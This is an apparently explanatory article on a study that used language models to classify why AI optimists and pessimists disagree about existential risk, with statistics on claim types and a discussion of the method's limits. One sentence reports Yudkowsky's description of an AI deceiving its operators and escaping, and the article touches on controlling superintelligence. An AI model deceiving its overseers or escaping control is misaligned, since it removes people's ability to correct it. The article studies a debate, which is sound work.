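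In a version from September 2026, claims about causes made up 40.1 per cent of the roots, forecasts 25.7 per cent, facts 19.0 per cent, value judgements 11.1 per cent and definitions about 4 per cent. So nearly two thirds of the roots concerned what AI will do or what causes what, the questions that determine *p* and *r* in the calculation. Agreeing on definitions would leave most of these disagreements unresolved.

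The models classified 1,656 of the pairs, or 18 per cent, as compatible, meaning that one person could hold both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. For arguments about jobs the figure was 63 per cent, so much of the disagreement about employment may be between people who are worried or hopeful about different things.

The figure of 4 per cent is probably too low, as two of the researchers' own examples suggest. The AI scientist Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them by improving AI gradually. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models traced the disagreement to three questions, none of them about a definition: whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether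 good AI systems could stop bad ones, and whether people would get a second chance after a failure. Those are real questions, but part of the conflict comes from the two men's different standards, since LeCun has in mind manageable risk and Yampolskiy a permanent guarantee. Airlines manage the risk of crashes well even though nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash.

The investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk can't be tested, while Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models classed the root of this conflict as factual. But it depends on what counts as a test, and Andreessen and Yudkowsky might still disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about AI. Truong and colleagues call the disagreement partly a dispute about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence. They also collected 19 optimistic and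 13 pessimistic arguments about whether precaution is premature or already overdue. Those arguments depend on how much proof people should demand before taking precautions, which facts about AI can't settle by themselves.

The researchers had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. Comparing arguments was harder. In about 74 per cent of cases, both models found the conflict that the third finally chose, and in about 60 per cent they agreed on its exact location. The guests are also an unusual group. One interviewer chose them, and about 88 per cent are men.

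The method has a more serious limitation for studying motte-and-bailey moves. The models filled in unstated premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, so a guest who used "control" in two senses would probably appear to have used it in only one. The researchers also excluded 40 pairs in which the same person had given both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about extinction, because they wanted to compare different people. Some of those guests may have changed their minds between episodes or been talking about different dangers, but those 40 pairs are still the best place to start looking for speakers who move between a motte and a bailey.
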